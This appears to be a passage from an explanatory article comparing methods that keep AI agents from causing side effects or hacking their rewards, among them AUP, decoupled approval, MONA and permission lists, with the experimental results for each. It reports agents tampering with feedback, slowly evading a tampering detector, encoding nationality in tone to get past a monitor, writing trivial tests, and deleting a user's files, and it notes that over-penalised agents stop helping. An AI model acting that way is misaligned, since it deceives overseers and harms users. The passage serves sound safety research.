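If the agent had to keep every omitted attribute constant, it would stop at the second row, which is the best the company can do. But someone has to think of safety before a rule can hold it at 3. The paper's other remedy is for people to revise the objective over time. At the starting point, an extra unit of resources raises utility four times as much when spent on speed as when spent on safety, so the company can let the agent pursue speed for a while and add safety later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an objective made of the attributes on which extra resources currently raise utility most leads to improvement near the current state. The proof assumes that the robot never wastes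 resources. Without that assumption, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

### Penalising change in general

Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein proposed measuring an agent's impact with a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent loses utility if these variables are likely to differ much from what they would have been if nobody had switched it on. The variables don't have to matter in themselves. The hope is that any large change in the world, including one that nobody foresaw, will affect some of them.

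Relative reachability, developed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, penalises an agent for closing off possibilities:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(0,\; \rho(b,s) - \rho(c,s)\big)$$

Here S is the set of all states of the world, c is the current state, b is a baseline state, and ρ measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a much larger penalty than moving the vase. However, the method has to cover every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs.

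Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a few auxiliary goals, which need not resemble anything people want. In the version used by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward for taking action a in its current state is

$$r(a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\Big(|V_1(a) - V_1(\varnothing)| + \dots + |V_n(a) - V_n(\varnothing)|\Big)$$

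Here r is the ordinary reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and ∅ means doing nothing. $V_i(a)$ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The penalty is the average change in the agent's ability to achieve these goals, multiplied by λ.

With λ = 1 and two arbitrary goals, such as being in the north of the city and having many boxes on board, the delivery agent might face these options:

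| Plan | Ordinary reward | Ability to achieve goal 1 | Ability to achieve goal 2 | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Take the main road | 4 | 9 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Cross a weak bridge, which collapses behind the van | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Copy the keys to every depot | 6 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Write a larger number in the reward register | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The penalty protects the bridge even though nobody listed it. It also discourages the agent from copying the keys, because gains in ability raise the penalty as much as losses do. But this agent still edits the register, because doing so affects neither auxiliary goal.

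The agent's choice also depends on λ. If we ignore the register, the agent copies the keys when λ is below about 0.44 and takes the main road when λ is between about 0.44 and about 8. Above that range, doing nothing scores best.

### The SafeLife experiment

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The grid also contained fragile green patterns that did not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of each game with where they would have been without the agent.

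They used a single auxiliary goal, which they did not choose by hand:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. A network called an autoencoder learned to compress each view into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.
3. A second network trained for a million steps to estimate how well the agent could achieve that reward.
4. The agent trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps in the basic version, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

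The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world kept changing by itself, this agent usually earned no reward.

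The auxiliary goal contained no information about which cells mattered. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so one arbitrary goal can stand in for others. Yet using four or eight goals worked worse than using one, and they could not explain why. Stronger penalties eventually made the agent stop moving. The researchers tested the agents in the environments used for training, and side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on a wider range of them.

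AUP also depends on an ontology, since the auxiliary goal can reflect only the features of the world that the autoencoder encodes. If the encoding kept only the sum of the register and the operators' approval, a fall in one could be cancelled by a rise in the other, leaving the auxiliary goal unaffected. A random formula applied to a blurred view of the grid did nearly as well as the autoencoder in the last task but much worse in the first, so the choice of encoding affects performance.

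### Offsetting and blocking intended consequences

Each of these penalties compares the world with a baseline, and the agent can exploit the comparison. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, which researchers call offsetting.

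A penalty on impact can also lead an agent to undermine the purpose of its task. If an agent delivers a box of medicine to a patient who would otherwise have stayed ill, the patient's recovery counts as an impact. The agent could reduce its penalty by delivering the box and then making sure the patient doesn't open it.

Comparing the world with its starting state is no better, because the agent is then penalized for changes it did not cause, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains. AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current step on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so putting it back does not reduce the robot's penalty. The patient's recovery likewise becomes part of the baseline once the medicine arrives. But the agent may still be penalized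 for the recovery when it delivers the medicine, and a large enough penalty would stop it from making the delivery.

### Side-effect penalties for language-model agents

AUP needs a learned estimate of how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal, and it gives designers no way to choose λ for a desired level of safety. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the estimates with scores from a panel of overseers. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. After each step, λ changes according to

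$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ measures the harm just observed, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1, one violation raises λ by as much as nine safe steps lower it. The method guarantees that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target if the default action is always safe and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

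Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games that include ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model oversaw it. In one game, when the target was 15%, violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as before. When the target was 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but average reward dropped from 54.0 to 39.5.

The guarantee covers only harm that somebody measures. The overseers judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, and another model counted violations using a fixed set of categories. The designers had therefore replaced the list of protected variables with a broader list of ethical concerns, which can still leave something out.

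*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do one another favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalising such harm reduced its rate among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of all favours that the agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatically reporting errors caused by earlier edits substantially reduced harmful favours and left the agents about as helpful.

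Other recent training methods penalise or reward particular kinds of behaviour. *RLVP* (2026) penalises violations of rules such as checking a file before changing it. On one benchmark this cut harmful actions roughly sixfold, although the small model it trained could rarely solve the tasks with or without the penalty. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained that coding model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not undoing them. Such training can prevent a side effect only if someone has already noticed it.

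### Separating feedback from the action that could corrupt it

An agent that learns from people's approval can tamper with the system that records that approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces decoupled approval, which removes the incentive for a class of such tampering. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, called the query. The approval it receives makes only the query more or less likely.

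Suppose one form of tampering adds 10 to every approval score the agent sees. The operators' true approval is 1 for delivering parcels and 0 for tampering. While learning, the agent tampers half the time.

| Action being scored | True approval | Average score in ordinary approval learning | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary learning, tampering raises its own score. With decoupling, it raises both scores by an average of 5, so delivering parcels stays ahead. The same reasoning works for any policy π. If the query is k and the corruption is c, the average update is

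$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k)]$$

where δ(k) is the true approval and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The expression splits in this way because the query is independent of the action that causes the corruption. The last factor is always zero, so the corruption has no effect on average.

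This argument requires the corruption to be the same for every query. If the agent could persuade the operators to add 10 only when it asks about tampering, the average score for tampering would be 10p, where p is how often it tampers. When p is above 0.1, this exceeds the score of 1 for honest work, so learning would make tampering more common.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can change its score by moving a block.

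| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The last two rows of the table both show 6% because agents sometimes bump into the blocks by accident. The detector stopped 98% of episodes when the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

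Training agents on approval of the action they took was enough to prevent most of the tampering. These agents looked only one step ahead, so they tampered when they came across a block but did not take extra steps to create an opportunity. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, whereas real people would make mistakes.

### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* uses this short-sightedness to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An overseer gives each action an approval score based on how useful they judge it will be later, so the agent can still make long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

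The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same feedback for both.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, not for covering the problem thoroughly. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with *MONA* earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training could improve it, and this instruction may have affected how it learned.

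In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case but their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the monitor by changing its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with *MONA* was unaffected by the swap and scored about as well as possible without using nationality. Tone had become an unlisted proxy for nationality, and one-step training removed the reason to create it.

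The third environment was a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent that planned far ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. When the overseer's judgements were accurate, an agent that planned only one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended. When the judgements were less accurate, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to finish the task, but if it planned too far ahead, it blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes again.

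The overseer also has to judge whether a plan seems good without observing how it turns out. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The summariser again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy responded to the hints.

A *MONA* agent gives up strategies that its overseer can't understand, including good ones. The paper's example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear or misleading the overseer about an action. And a model may still pursue longer schemes because of other parts of its training.

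### Listing what the agent may do

Designers can list the changes an agent may make instead of the variables it must protect, so that anything they forget is off limits rather than open to the agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this idea to measure side effects in office work. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as a violation.

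Eleven language models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when a request was ambiguous, for example when a user asked the model to forward an email and two had the same subject line. The models had instructions to ask in such cases. For unambiguous requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. These figures measure permission, not harm, so some of the changes may have been harmless or even welcome.

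In a test on 115 of the tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced violations by 52% to 71% for three models but also lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Coding agents can do more damage because they often have access to a whole computer. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that an investor lost almost all the files on a laptop after giving the model full access. According to the model's system card, it could treat an action as allowed unless someone had explicitly prohibited it.

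*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 150 coding tasks in which an agent might do harm while doing what the user asked. One task is to write a script that appends one file's contents to another and can safely run more than once. An agent can meet the second requirement by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but completed only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. The researchers had reworded ordinary tasks until weaker models caused harm, so the results show that such failures carry over to stronger models but don't measure how often they happen in everyday use.

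Making changes reversible requires even less knowledge of what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and lets the agent undo its own mistakes. The agent corrected itself in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still review every change in all 11. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. The method can't recall an email or undo a delivery, and a user may approve a harmful change without noticing it.

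### Which failures each method reduces

These methods mostly depend on different kinds of knowledge, so they reduce different failures:

| Method | What designers must supply | Side effects | Proxies | Substitutes | Variables missing from the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | The protected variable and a baseline for it | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced |
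| Relative reachability | A baseline and a model of which states the agent can reach | Reduced if hard to reverse | Reduced if following the proxy closes off options | Reduced if the route closes off options | Not reduced, if the missing variable distinguishes states |
| AUP | A do-nothing action and auxiliary goals | Reduced if they change the agent's abilities | Reduced if following the proxy changes its abilities | Reduced if the route changes its abilities | Reduced only if the auxiliary goals respond to the variable |
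| Decoupled approval | Sound approval of individual actions | Reduced if the approver foresees them | Reduced | Reduced if tampering affects all scores equally | Reduced, since the agent needs no such variable |
| *MONA* | Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes | Reduced if the overseer foresees them | Reduced if exploiting them takes several steps | Reduced if the route takes several steps | Reduced, since the agent needs no such variable |
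| Permission list | The actions each task requires | Reduced if they require other actions | Reduced if exploiting them requires other actions | Reduced if the route requires other actions | Reduced, if a separate program checks the actions |

The approval methods don't require finding a variable in the agent's world model, because they rely on the judgement of people or another model. If the operators don't know that heavy vans are damaging an old bridge, they will approve the route. AUP might still protect the bridge, because losing it would make other goals harder to achieve. But AUP doesn't penalise editing the register, which decoupled approval and a permission list can both discourage.

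Combining the methods therefore covers more cases than any one of them alone, but not every case. For example, the delivery agent could still falsely tell the operators that a missing parcel has arrived. It has permission to send them messages, it gets credit for the delivery immediately, and the message barely changes what else it can do. Operators who believe the message will also approve of it.
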